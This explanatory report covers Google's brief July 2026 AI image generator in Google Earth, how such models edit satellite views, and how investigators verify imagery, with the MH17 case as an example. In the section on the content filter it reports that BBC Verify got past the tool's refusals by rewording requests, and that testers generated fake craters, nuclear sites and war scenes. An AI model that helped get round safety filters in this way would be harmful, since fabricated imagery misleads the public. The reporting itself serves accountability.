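# Google's withdrawal of the AI image generator in Google Earth, July 2026

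## What the tool did, and how it was launched and withdrawn

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to the web version of Google Earth, its free globe viewer. A user could zoom in on any real place, type a request, and get a photorealistic picture of that place with the requested change. Researchers and journalists used the tool to make pictures of bomb craters, a nuclear plant and military positions that did not exist. Google withdrew the tool on 31 July.

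Google Earth shows the planet as a globe that people can turn, tilt and enlarge. Google assembles the current view from satellite images, aerial photographs and 3D models of terrain and buildings. This view is not live, and it is not always recent. Google Earth also has an archive of older, dated images, which Google includes in its standard plan. PetaPixel's *Google Earth Adds Historical Imagery to Track Location Changes Over Time* (2024) gives the example of a black-and-white picture of San Francisco that pilots from Oakland Airport took in 1938.

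Nano Banana 2 is Google's trade name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a model that makes and edits pictures. It belongs to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) announced it on 26 February 2026 as a faster model with most of the abilities of Nano Banana Pro, which Google had released the previous November. Google immediately added it to the Gemini app, Google Search, its advertising tools and its interface for outside developers. For five months before the Google Earth launch, anyone could take a screenshot of Google Earth, upload it to the Gemini app and ask for a change. The July feature let users do the same thing with one button inside the map.

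Google had been adding AI features to Google Earth for most of a year by then. According to Google's release notes, an assistant that answers typed questions about the map arrived in September 2025, and in May 2026 it began using whatever was on the user's screen as context. Google also added a tool that month that compares imagery from two years and marks where the ground has changed. Those features help people find out what is at a location, while the image generator used the view on the screen to produce a picture of something that wasn't there.

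### One request, from map to saved picture

Google's help page for the feature, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, describes the steps. The user opens or creates a project, a personal map that holds their own pins, shapes and notes. They adjust the view to the place, height and angle they want, then click "Create image" in the toolbar. Google Earth captures the current map view as the base image, which the model then alters.

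Google mentions no other geographic input. The model may also have received coordinates, elevation figures or the date of the imagery, but nothing in the documentation suggests it, and the design needs only a picture and a sentence.

A box then opens, and the user describes the change in a sentence. Google's sample requests are mild: a park with a playground on an empty lot, more trees and bike lanes on a street, a small solar farm on a hillside. The user clicks again and waits "a few moments", in Google's words. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* put the wait at seconds. The generated image then appears, with forward and back controls for switching between the views before and after the change.

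The user can change the picture by clicking "Refine image" and typing a further request. Someone might ask for a solar farm, then for more panels, then for an access road. Google recommends this back-and-forth to developers as the normal way to work with the model. Each round can introduce small departures from the original terrain, so anyone who later examines a picture is more likely to find them if it has been refined several times.

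Finally, the user can click "Save to Project". Google Earth then attaches the image to a placemark, which is a pin on the user's own map, and stores the camera position so that the user can return to the same angle. The globe itself does not change, so another person who visits the same hillside in Google Earth does not see the solar farm.

Google put a visible watermark and an invisible one on each generated image. Users could save the images only inside Google Earth projects, and Google offered no direct way to download them or share them elsewhere. Users could still take screenshots, which Google complained about when it withdrew the feature a day later.

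Google states in the help page that the feature uses "overhead imagery only", yet in the launch post it promises a Roman street scene. Google was probably excluding Street View, its collection of ground-level photographs, as a source for the base image. At the top of the help page, it lists satellite, aerial and 3D imagery as the raw material, and a user can tilt a 3D view a long way towards the horizon. If so, the restriction applied only to the base image, and the generated picture could show whatever the user requested.

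### How the model keeps the place and changes what is in it

Google has not explained how Nano Banana 2 edits a picture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card (a data sheet published alongside a model), lists the inputs (text and images, among others) and outputs (text and images), and names Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. It does not describe how editing works. However, researchers have described many other editing models in detail, and those models share a general principle.

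An editing model generates an entire new picture, using the old one as a guide. Even the parts that look untouched are usually new output that closely resembles the original. This differs from retouching a photograph by hand in Photoshop, where a person pastes a new object over some of the pixels and leaves the rest alone.

*VIBE* (2026), which presents a compact editing model, distinguishes two common ways to give an image generator the source picture that guides it. In the first, software compresses the source picture into a grid of numbers and stacks it onto the grid that will become the new picture, so that each spot in the new picture is paired with the matching spot in the old one. In the second, software converts the source picture into tokens, small packets of numbers like those in which a language model receives words, and places them in the same input sequence as everything else.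 Gemini models take text and images together in a single input, so the second method seems more likely for Nano Banana 2, but this is a guess.

Image-editing models learn from examples to make a new object match its surroundings. *VIBE* used about 15 million triplets, each made up of a source picture, an instruction, and the picture that should result. In a good triplet, the two pictures differ only where the instruction requires it, and the new object has the same light and perspective as its surroundings. After training on enough of these, the model produces pictures with the same property, without anyone writing a rule about shadows. If the trees in the base image cast shadows to the north-west, a new building with a shadow to the north-west is the output that best fits the training examples. *Modify Prompts*, apparently an unofficial copy of Google's own prompting advice, says that edits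 by the Nano Banana models will match "the style, lighting, and perspective of the original image".

For harder requests, Nano Banana 2 generates interim images to settle the composition before it produces the final picture. Google calls these "thought images" in its developer guide. The final picture can be anywhere from 512 pixels across to 4K.

An image model can preserve the layout of a scene from a small part of the source picture. *Keep The Essentials* (2026) describes a method meant to speed up image editing by discarding 90% of the source picture's tokens before the model runs. The edits still worked and the structure of the scene survived when the method chose which tokens to keep, but a cruder way of discarding them visibly altered a wardrobe and a teddy bear. The tests used everyday scenes and a different model, so the 90% figure does not carry over to satellite views, though the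 general finding probably does. A generated image can have every road and shoreline in the right place even though the model has drawn most of the surface anew, so a viewer who recognises the layout can tell where the picture is set but has little evidence that the rest is accurate.

Image models can also have the opposite fault and make changes that nobody requested. Many of them use diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps until a picture emerges. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) traces stray changes to this process, because each step operates on the whole picture and entangles the edited region with its surroundings. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one edit that moved an elephant although the instruction did not call for it, and another that made a person better-looking.

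Google does not disclose whether Nano Banana 2 uses diffusion, but the model card lists some related weaknesses, including occasional confusion about left and right, limited 3D reasoning, and characters that sometimes change between input and output. The card also lists "infrequent copying/pasting" from the user's picture into the generated one, apparently as a defect, which would make sense for a model that normally redraws the picture.

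### The five uses Google suggested

In the cheerful launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) told users to pick a place and "type whatever you want to see", and offered five ideas, each with a sample request.

Teachers could show a class the ruins of Pompeii and ask for a "hyper-realistic view" of the town in 78 AD, the year before Vesuvius buried it. Learners could ask for an infographic about the Statue of Liberty, for which Gemini would look up the facts and Nano Banana would draw the graphic. Architects and planners could turn an empty lot in Tokyo into a shopping district to show clients. Homeowners could put a cabin beside a lake. Anyone could turn Google's campus in Mountain View into a science-fiction city with glass domes and flying transport pods.

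The five images differ considerably in how much of what they show is real. The infographic is a drawing with claims that a reader can look up. Nobody will mistake the flying pods for a survey photograph. The Pompeii image is harder to judge because it looks like evidence about the past but is mostly conjecture. Engadget's *Nano Banana image generation comes to Google Earth* pointed out on launch day that there were no satellite cameras 2,000 years ago. The Tokyo lot and the cabin are the closest to ordinary satellite imagery, since both show a plausible modern thing in a real modern place.

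The cabin is worth taking apart. The user finds an open lot by a lake and types: "Add a modern lakefront cabin built from sustainably sourced local materials". Google promised a photorealistic rendering of the house "nestled perfectly in the actual landscape". Given the documented steps and the way editing models work, the contents of such a picture sort out roughly like this:

| Part of the picture | Where it comes from |
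|---|---|
| The location, the shoreline, the lie of the land | Real; Google Earth's imagery, by way of the base image, and only as recent as that imagery |
| The camera angle and the direction of the light | Real; the base image again |
| Trees, grass and water around the lot | A redrawn version of real things, usually close to the original, with no guarantee of an exact match |
| The cabin | Invented |
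| Its shadow, and any path, deck or clearing around it | Invented, to fit the real light and terrain |
| The "local materials" | Invented; a texture that suits the phrase, with no known link to what anyone sells or fells nearby |
| The ground that the cabin covers | Gone from the picture |

The tool also invented the size of the cabin. The request contains no dimensions, and Google mentions no step to check the building against the plot, the slope or the distance to the water. Android Authority's *This new Google Earth feature will change how you explore the world* (2026), a favorable preview, conceded that users would not get construction plans.

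Adding a cabin to a picture of a lakeshore is harmless when someone is daydreaming about a lake house, because the person who typed the request knows the cabin doesn't exist. But someone who later sees the picture without the request sees a believable building on a real shore, in real light, with no visible seam. The same steps would add a crater if the user typed "crater" instead of "cabin".

### From launch to withdrawal

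Google published the launch post on Thursday 30 July 2026. Engadget's and Android Authority's stories about it are both timestamped 12:30 UTC, probably because Google had set a press embargo until then. Google said the feature was available globally that day to everyone who used Google Earth on the web, but Android Authority reported that it would reach accounts gradually, starting that day.

Some of the first users had fun with the tool. A PhoneArena writer used it to make an image of the Statue of Liberty riding the Sphinx (*Want to see Lady Liberty riding the Sphinx?*). People who use satellite imagery as evidence were less pleased, and several of them tested what the tool would refuse. Google first defended the feature. On the Thursday, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), the company posted on X that it took misinformation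 seriously, that every picture carried its SynthID watermark, and that it blocked images on harmful topics.

Google held that position until the following afternoon, US Eastern time. It announced the withdrawal, also on X, at 17:54 UTC on Friday 31 July, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. This was a little over 29 hours after the first stories about the launch. PC Gamer added the news to its article at 18:00 UTC and NPR at 18:15.

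Press accounts give other figures. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) gives less than a day, which is about five hours too short. Kitson (2026), in *Google disables AI tool for Google Earth after 24 hours*, rounded down. NPR's "a day after" is right by the calendar, and "under 48 hours", also reported, is true but imprecise. The 29-hour figure measures only the time between two announcements. Google has not published when the button disappeared, and with a gradual rollout some users would have had the tool for much less time, or never.

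Google withdrew the tool in July, although a few sources seem to put the withdrawal in August because of time zones or late coverage. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) is dated 1 August because it was published at 5:40 a.m. in Singapore, when it was still the evening of 31 July in UTC. Hong (2026) wrote *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* on 7 August, a week after the withdrawal. "Quietly" is a stretch, since Google announced the decision on its public news account, although the product's release notes record neither the launch nor the withdrawal.

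Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, reproduced Google's statement in full. Google accepted that people place a special trust in Google Earth to show them the world accurately. It said that geospatial professionals (people who work with maps and location data) had found useful purposes for the feature, but that other people were sharing screenshots of generated images that "appear to violate our policies". Google was therefore rolling the feature back "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". In its defence, Google added that the generated images had never appeared in the main Google Earth for others to see and that they carried a watermark.

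Google did not say which policies the screenshots appeared to violate or, as Schenck noted, what the stronger guardrails would block. It implied that the tool would return only by using the word "while". Many outlets, and the update note on the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, called the rollback temporary, which is a fair reading, but Google did not use that word. It gave no date for a return and no conditions that an outsider could check.

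The help page labels the image generator "Experimental", though the launch post did not. Google's terms for Experimental features in Google Earth allow the company to change, suspend or discontinue any of them at any time without notice, so it was not obliged to give a date.

### Whether the tool has come back

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the image generator has returned. The best evidence is Google's list of Experimental features in Google Earth, which did not include image generation in late November. The list contained the question-answering assistant, the change detector, a flight simulator, weather forecasts and several tools for map data.

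The release notes also suggest that the tool did not return, but they are weaker evidence. They run to 30 November and list no relaunch, but they also omit the July launch. The only entry for 30 July concerns a map layer of surface water. The notes alone therefore can't rule out an unannounced return, but one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed with so many people watching by then, and no news report from September onwards describes one.

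Google has kept adding AI to Google Earth in the meantime. In October it introduced 15-day temperature and rainfall forecasts generated by its AI models. The statement said the withdrawal applied to "this feature in Google Earth". It did not cover Nano Banana 2 itself or the older way of making the same kind of picture, which was to upload a screenshot of the map to the Gemini app.

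## How investigators use Google Earth to check claims

Many of the people who objected to the image generator use Google Earth to check whether other people's pictures are genuine. Newsrooms, human rights groups and volunteers do this open-source investigation, which means researching events using public material such as videos, maps and satellite images. They compare a disputed picture with reference imagery, which is pictures of the same place that everyone accepts as real. They usually look in Google Earth first because it is free and covers nearly the whole planet.

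### Finding the place

If someone posts a video and says it shows a hospital hit by an air strike last week, investigators first have to establish where the camera was, which they call geolocation. *Searching the Earth* (2015), a guide from Bellingcat, one of the best-known groups in the field, defines geolocation as comparing the landmarks in a picture with other images of the place, often satellite images, to confirm the location.

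Investigators first list the features in a photo or video that cannot easily move, such as the shape of a roof, a bend in the road, a row of trees, a water tower or the hills behind. They then look for a possible location, which the caption often names. Shop signs or number plates may narrow the search. Finding the spot takes minutes if the image shows a hospital and the named town has only one, but it can take far longer. A Ukrainian military television channel broadcast footage of missile launchers in the field on 16 July 2014, and Bellingcat took 19 months to work out where it was filmed, according to First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*.

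Once investigators have found a candidate location, they compare its layout with the video. The satellite camera looks down and the video camera looks sideways, so they mostly compare the order of objects and the angles between them. If the water tower stands directly behind the left end of the roof in the video, the camera was somewhere on the straight line that runs through both on the map. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. Investigators can also check sizes. Bellingcat's *Google Earth Pro*, an entry in the group's toolkit for researchers, explains how to measure ships, helicopters and plots of land with the desktop program's ruler. Street-level photographs help with details that satellite images don't show, such as windows.

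A single matching roof is weak evidence because many roofs look alike, but a dozen features in the right arrangement are unlikely to match by chance. Investigators must also look for features that don't fit, since a road in the wrong place can rule out a match unless the road has been rerouted.

Investigators often finish a check by publishing a screenshot as proof. Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* describes the usual format as a Google Earth image beside the disputed frame. Investigators have included such pairs in human rights reports and court submissions.

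### Why the dates matter as much as the pictures

A video of a hospital may come from the town named in the claim but be three years old. Geolocation alone won't show that the video is old, but investigators can often tell by comparing it with the archive of older images in Google Earth.

Suppose the hospital in the video has a new wing. The wing is missing from an archive image of March 2023 and present in one from September 2023, so the video was filmed after March 2023. The video also shows the water tower, which is gone from an image of May 2024, so it was filmed before May 2024. The May 2024 image is therefore enough to rule out an air strike in July 2026, without anyone examining the smoke or the rubble.

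How precisely this method can date a picture depends on how often satellites photographed the place and on the kind of change. Demolition is a good marker because demolished buildings are rarely rebuilt. Parked vehicles, grass and wet soil are less reliable because they can change and change back, so investigators look for several that point to the same date.

The same reasoning works on pictures taken from the air. DFRLab's *Lie in the Sky* (2016) describes images that the Russian Defence Ministry said it had taken after an air strike. Buildings that the strike had destroyed were still standing in the images, so the images were taken before the strike.

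Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, centred the case against Google's new feature on dates. Van Ess's post *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* appeared in the newsletter Digital Digging on launch day. In a passage that jmason.ie's *How to plant a nuclear plant in Iran* (2026) reproduces, van Ess describes Google Earth and Street View together as a photographic record of the physical world, with more than 280 billion Street View images from over 110 countries. The dates, not the size, make this record useful for checking claims. "Dated is the whole trick," van Ess writes, because a dated picture lets you prove when something appeared. The post's example is from 2014.

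### The Russian ministry's MH17 pictures

On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army was fighting pro-Russian separatists. All 298 people on board died. At a press conference four days later, the Russian Defence Ministry presented six satellite pictures of what it said were Ukrainian air defences.

The ministry's argument relied on the movement of Buks, mobile launchers for anti-aircraft missiles. A picture dated 14 July showed one at a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk, and a picture dated 17 July showed the same base without it. Another picture dated 17 July showed two Buks in open country near the village of Zaroshchenske, within range of the airliner. According to the ministry's dates, they had left by 18 July. Anyone who accepted these dates would suspect the Ukrainian army.

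Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) tested the dates against Google Earth's archive, which had images of the base from 30 May, 19 June, 2 July and 21 July 2014. The investigators ignored the launcher at first and studied the ground. The table lists the main features in the order Bellingcat concluded they were photographed.

| Feature at the base | Google Earth, 30 May | Ministry, "14 July" | Ministry, "17 July" | Google Earth, 19 June | Google Earth, 2 July |
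|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of fluid beside a leaking vehicle | None | Small | Larger | Much larger | Not compared |
| Path through a patch of vegetation | Absent | Present | Not compared | Present | Vegetation gone |
| Bare patterns in the soil | Visible | Visible | Visible | Overgrown | Overgrown |

The vegetation is the simplest evidence. In the ministry's "14 July" picture it has a path through it, as it did on 19 June. But the whole patch was gone by 2 July and still missing on 21 July. For the ministry's date to be right, the plants would have had to grow back by 14 July with the same path through them, then disappear again by 21 July.

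A military vehicle parked at right angles to four others was leaking something, presumably oil, and Bellingcat used the growing pool to put the pictures in order. It concluded that the "14 July" picture was taken between 31 May and 17 June, and the "17 July" picture between 1 and 18 June. These exact ranges assume that at least a day passed between one size of pool and the next, but the broader finding that both pictures were weeks old does not depend on that assumption.

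The evidence about the two launchers near Zaroshchenske is weaker. Bellingcat compared soil marks in the ministry's pictures with Google Earth images from 16 July and 13 September, and found three dark patches in a field that seemed to fade over time. All three were dark in the ministry's "17 July" picture and one had faded in its "18 July" picture, but all three were already pale in Google Earth's image of 16 July. Bellingcat said it was beyond doubt that both of the ministry's pictures were taken before 16 July. That conclusion is too strong if the patches were damp soil, because rain can darken the soil again. However, other marks in the ground also suggested that the pictures were taken before that date.

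Bellingcat also argued from compression levels and file data that someone had altered the pictures in Photoshop. This argument convinced fewer people, partly because people may also use Photoshop just to add a caption or resize a picture. In 2016 Bellingcat had Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on open-source intelligence, examine the pictures with different forensic software. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, said afterwards that the pictures were heavily edited, with clouds and Buk launchers added to some, according to a report on the site of the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. Comparing the pictures with dated images does not depend on this forensic analysis.

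#### The image from the day itself

Google Earth had no image of the base from 17 July, so Bellingcat's readers paid for one from DigitalGlobe, the satellite company that supplied Google's images of the area. Its satellite had passed over at 11:08 local time, about five hours before the missile hit the aircraft. The ministry's picture was marked 11:32, with no time zone. In either Kyiv or Moscow time, the two pictures were taken at most 36 minutes apart.

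Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five discrepancies between the purchased image and the ministry's pictures of the base. Most importantly, the purchased image shows the launcher still in the vehicle yard. It also shows other vehicles where they were on 2 July, while the ministry's picture shows them in their positions from April and May. Vegetation in the ministry's picture is missing from the purchased image, as it is from the other July images. The ministry's pictures show worn patches in the grass that match Google Earth's image of 30 May but do not appear in the purchased image. Plough marks in a field are visible in the purchased image but not in the ministry's picture.

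This proves that the ministry's pictures of the base were not taken on the dates it gave, so they could not show that the launcher had left on 17 July. It does not prove who shot down the aircraft, and an image from 11:08 does not prove where the launcher was that afternoon. Bellingcat had circumstantial reasons to doubt that the launcher went anywhere. Separatists surrounded the base, and the day before they had captured two of its soldiers who had gone to the next town.

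Bellingcat ruled out the possibility that the ministry had mixed up its files, because the ministry had answered earlier accusations by insisting that the images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". That shows only that the ministry stood by the dates after others had challenged them, not that it knew they were wrong when it first gave them. Whether the misdating was deliberate or a mistake, the pictures were worthless as evidence about 17 July.

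#### Whether to trust Google's dates

All of this depends on the dates in the archive being right. Bellingcat addressed this in a separate article, *Who to Trust, Google or the Russian MoD?*, subtitled "A Guide to Verifying Google Earth Satellite Image Dates". Some readers doubted Google at the time, though people now often quote the headline as if the choice had always been obvious.

In *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine* (TEEJ, 2015), a discussion thread on the sceptics' forum Metabunk, one member argued that Google Earth was never meant for dating images. The member said people had reported images stamped July with snow on the ground, though without a confirmed case. The objection was fair, but dates could be checked against DigitalGlobe's public catalogue, which listed each image's date, coordinates and satellite. Another member looked up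 2 July 2014 and found a small preview whose clouds exactly matched those in Google Earth's image for that date.

The check relies on DigitalGlobe instead of Google for the image's date. This is better because DigitalGlobe recorded the date when it took the image. The ministry could be right only if DigitalGlobe had misdated several images of one base and the wrong dates happened to fit the growth of an oil stain.

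Anyone could repeat the main comparison at home. Bellingcat's *How to Find Historical Imagery of Russia's Faked Satellite Photos* (2015) explains how in four steps: installing Google Earth Pro, typing in the coordinates of the base, switching on historical imagery, and moving a slider through the dates. The case became famous in large part because readers could check the comparison themselves without having to take Bellingcat's word for it.

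### Why satellite images were hard to fake

The MH17 pictures show that people could fake satellite evidence long before image generators, but it was harder than faking a street-level photograph. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that satellite imagery had been "kind of a safe bet" for verification. A few companies and institutions control most of it, and a view from hundreds of miles up was hard to imitate.

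Investigators can also check an image against satellite orbits. A satellite passes over a given place at predictable times, and commercial operators record its position and viewing angle. If a forger attributes a picture to a particular company on a particular morning, others can check that claim. Another company may also have photographed the same place that day, which would give investigators a picture outside the forger's control to compare it with.

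These protections work best when somebody asks for a picture's source. They do little for a person who scrolls past an uncredited picture. They are also weak against a government that uses its own satellites and publishes no catalogue of their images, which is why Bellingcat had to date the Russian pictures from the oil and weeds visible in them.

### Old, stitched and censored images

Google Earth is a good reference, but it has faults that a careful investigator has to allow for.

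Google Earth's images can be old, and its archive has gaps. For nearly two years it had no image of the Donetsk area from the day of the MH17 disaster. Google added one in June 2016, according to Bellingcat's *New Google Earth Satellite Update Confirms Presence of Buk in Eastern Ukraine* (2016). Bellingcat had bought part of the same DigitalGlobe image a year earlier, but not the section showing a Buk launcher. Google Earth included that section for free.

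The ordinary view is also a patchwork, which Google assembles from strips that satellites or aircraft photographed on different days, so the images of two neighbouring fields may be months apart. Van Ess's remark that every frame has a date is true of the strips, but the whole view on the screen has no single date. Software also has to correct each strip for the tilt of the camera and the shape of the land, and Bellingcat's *About Maps and Satellites* notes that companies do this differently, which affects accuracy. If a building seems to shift a few metres between two images, the cause is probably this correction rather than real movement.

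Satellite images may also be censored. The Federation of American Scientists has documented Google blurring military sites and prisons in France and Belgium. In 2018, it found that Yandex, the Russian mapping service, had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. A Dutch company once sold the federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. In spring 2026, the satellite company Planet withheld its images of the Middle East at the request of the US government.

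So far, most of this censorship has been easy to spot, because a blur marks the hidden site and a service in another country often has a clear picture of it. The federation worries that a government could instead press a mapping company to replace the image of a missile silo with convincing farmland. Foreign intelligence agencies have their own satellites and would not be fooled, but researchers who depend on public maps might be.

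### Whether a fake borrows the map's credibility

Van Ess's main argument is that a picture made inside Google Earth has an advantage over other fakes because it "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on" (quoted in AFP's *Google launches new satellite image AI tool alarming researchers*). Van Ess says the forgery need not be convincing by itself. In one of several test images, van Ess added a nuclear plant to real terrain in Iran.

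One claim is that the fake passes the checks described above because most of what it shows is real. A separate claim is that people believe it because they trust Google Earth.

In a small test, a writer for the technology magazine Stuff asked ChatGPT to invent a satellite image of central London after a flood. The image looked plausible at first, but some buildings had the wrong shape and major roads were crooked, and comparing it with Google Earth immediately exposed it as fake. An AI image based on a real view of London keeps the real layout, so an investigator will be able to confirm the location, but that won't show whether the event in the image happened.

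But this advantage comes from the base image, which a forger could get without Google's AI image generator. Months before the launch, someone faked damage to a US naval base in Bahrain, starting from an ordinary Google Earth capture. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, anlen and Gregory (2026) concede that other tools could achieve similar results. They object to making it effortless inside a trusted platform, so that the product people use to see real places also generates invented ones. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* compares this to Oxford University Press adding a generator of new words to its online dictionary.

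It is plausible that people believe a false aerial picture more readily when they think it comes from Google Earth, but nobody seems to have measured this. Google would struggle to dispute the claim because, when it withdrew the tool, it acknowledged that people trust Google Earth.

Google replied that the generated images never appeared in the main Google Earth for others to see. This is true as far as anyone knows, and it matters more than some critics allowed. The archive was intact, so an investigator who opened Google Earth on 31 July 2026 and went back to June 2014 would have found the same oil stain. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* quotes OSINTtechnical, an X account with nearly 2 million followers, on the "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery. Any such damage was to people's confidence, because the reference images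 had not changed.

The reply is much weaker for people who see the picture outside Google Earth. Investigators publish their proof as screenshots, and generated images also left Google Earth as screenshots. A reader who gets only the picture can't tell whether it came from the map or the generator. If an image is from the archive, investigators can still let readers check it in Google Earth by publishing its coordinates and date, as Bellingcat did.

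Google Earth is less useful for checking news. The Russian ministry made claims about the past, and dated images from before and after contradicted them. But if someone posts a picture of a crater and says it appeared yesterday, the newest image in Google Earth may be a year old. That image would show the same roads and roofs with no crater, whether or not the crater is real.

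## What the content filter let through

People can rarely tell from Google Earth's archive whether a crater appeared yesterday, so it mattered whether the image generator would draw one on request. To stop such pictures, Google relied on a content filter, the checks that decide whether the tool refuses a typed request. The watermarks could only help people recognise a picture as AI-generated after the tool had made it.

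### What Google said it blocked

Google described the filter in a single sentence, in its reply to van Ess on X on launch day: "we prevent image creation on harmful topics and are continually updating our protections". It did not name the topics. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy*, published the next day, said it was unclear what Google counts as harmful.

Google also linked to its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which is longer but not much more help. It dates from December 2024, nineteen months before the launch, and does not mention maps or satellite images. Its misinformation section forbids five things: fraud and other deceptive actions, impersonation, misleading claims of expertise, misleading claims about government, democratic processes or harmful health practices, and passing off generated content as purely human work. The fraud rule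 covers deceptive actions, and the other four apply only when the user acts "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

These rules can allow or forbid a picture of a burning oil terminal, depending on how the user intends to use it. Google separately bans content that "facilitates" violence or terrorism, but a picture of a bomb crater doesn't obviously help anyone carry out a bombing.

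Google's account of enforcement has the same gap. In a similarly named help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse. Its examples for illegal activities, privacy violations and child abuse material are attempts to generate the content, while its example for fraud and deception is "using" content the user has already generated. Google can warn rule-breakers and restrict repeat offenders' accounts, but to catch a deceptive satellite image this way, it would have to find out how someone used a screenshot on another website.

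### What the testers requested

Van Ess tried four scenes on launch day, each with a one-sentence prompt: refugees near the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a fatal crash on an Amsterdam street, and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. "Nothing was refused," van Ess told NPR.

Joseph Cox of the technology site 404 Media reported on van Ess's findings in *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* and ran further tests. According to an extract on FlowingData, a blog about data and graphics, the tool put skyscrapers in a rural area, protesters outside Google's own buildings, a bomb crater in Los Angeles, and a homeless encampment in a part of that city where homelessness is a major political issue.

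NPR "easily" generated images of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, on fire and the US Capitol complex under water. Axios added missile sites to images of Iran and craters to images of an American air base, using a few words for each and at no charge. PC Gamer asked for tanks and troops on a street near its writer's home and got them, though some of the tanks were as large as buildings.

In an article, the Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers track the world's nuclear weapons, used the tool to draw a Russian silo for intercontinental missiles next to a real one and asked readers to identify the fake, which is on the left. Researchers count silos in satellite images to estimate the size of nuclear forces, so a convincing extra silo could mislead them in a way that a fake image of the Capitol burning would not.

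AFP ran its tests on Friday 31 July, the day after Google's assurance about harmful topics. The tool produced all seven of the scenes that AFP listed:

- an explosion in Paris
- a nuclear site in Iran
- a bomb crater in Russia
- an Islamic State training ground in Syria
- floods across Bangladesh
- a migrant caravan camped at the US–Mexico border
- a "suspicious warehouse" with vans in the US state of Georgia, which President Trump has falsely accused of widespread election fraud.

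Tech Brew also found on Friday that the tool would still put a nuclear plant in Iran, although Google had said it was making continual updates. Van Ess had used this example, the best known, in the headline of a widely shared post the day before, and Google had replied to the post.

Only BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, seems to have had requests refused. According to Malwarebytes' *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026), the tool had some guardrails, and the BBC team got past them by changing its requests. The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* lists three of the team's pictures, which show Russian tanks in Kyiv, the Eiffel Tower lying on its side and the Great Pyramid disappearing into a sinkhole. Neither article identifies the refused requests. Rewording them may have broken a clearer rule than making the fake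 craters did, because Google's policy explicitly forbids getting around safety filters.

Van Ess's experience and the BBC's are compatible because they asked for different things, and a filter that catches some requests can miss four others. Google may also have changed the filter between the tests, and AI models can respond differently to the same words. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that the tool had "very few guardrails", which fits the evidence better than saying it had none.

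### Why there is no refusal rate

The testers named about two dozen scenes that the tool produced, but nobody published a full list of attempts, so these examples don't show how often the filter failed. Reporters may not have mentioned refusals, which make a duller story than a picture of a burning island.

Van Ess said that nothing was refused, but four requests are very few. A filter that refused half of all such requests at random would still let four in a row through about one time in sixteen. The testers also chose requests that would be alarming if they worked, so their results are weak evidence of how the filter treated ordinary users, including how often it refused harmless requests, which nobody seems to have tested.

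The tests are still good evidence against Google's claim that it prevented images on harmful topics. A handful of fake war scenes, including a bombed hospital in Gaza, is enough to show that it often didn't, assuming Google considers such scenes harmful. Several newsrooms independently generated such pictures within about a day, apparently without much effort.

The daily limit on images may have held back casual users more than the filter did. PC Gamer reported that ordinary users could make only a couple of images a day, leaving little room to refine a poor one. New customers of Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, could get more through a free trial, and paid access cost $75 to $150 a month. One good picture is enough for a hoax, though these restrictions might discourage someone who wants to make dozens of fakes for fun.

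### Demonstrations and other uses

Nearly all the pictures described so far came from people trying to show that the tool was dangerous, who said openly that the pictures were fake. Some news coverage obscured this. Hong wrote that users "began abusing the system to create false images meant for disinformation", but the two examples given, a nuclear plant in Iran and refugees near the Mexican border, were scenes van Ess had made as a warning.

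The best evidence of other use comes from GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that verifies pictures and videos from conflicts. Before the withdrawal, it wrote on X that it was "already observing individuals exploiting" the tool to fabricate military positions and relabel buildings as schools. If an army bombs a warehouse, a picture that labels the building as a school can make the strike look like an atrocity, and the ruins may not be enough to show what the building was.

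GeoConfirmed's volunteers regularly examine this kind of material, so their report deserves some weight. But in the post as quoted in the press, they give no count or examples and do not say whether anyone presented the pictures as real. They said that people were "experimenting" with manipulating information, which could describe propagandists, pranksters or other researchers running the same tests as van Ess. They also called disinformation the primary, "and perhaps only", practical use of the tool. That is too strong, since Google said that geospatial professionals had found useful purposes for it, and some people were plainly just playing, such as the users Axios mentions who put whales offshore.

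Google did not distinguish demonstrations from attempts to deceive. It withdrew the tool because people were sharing screenshots that "appear to violate our policies", but the screenshots that drew the most attention were demonstrations. A journalist who publishes an image of a fake crater and calls it fake is not trying to deceive anyone, and Google's policy allows documentary exceptions. Either Google applied its policy more broadly than the wording suggests, or it had seen other pictures that it chose not to describe.

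### Why the request is a poor guide to harm

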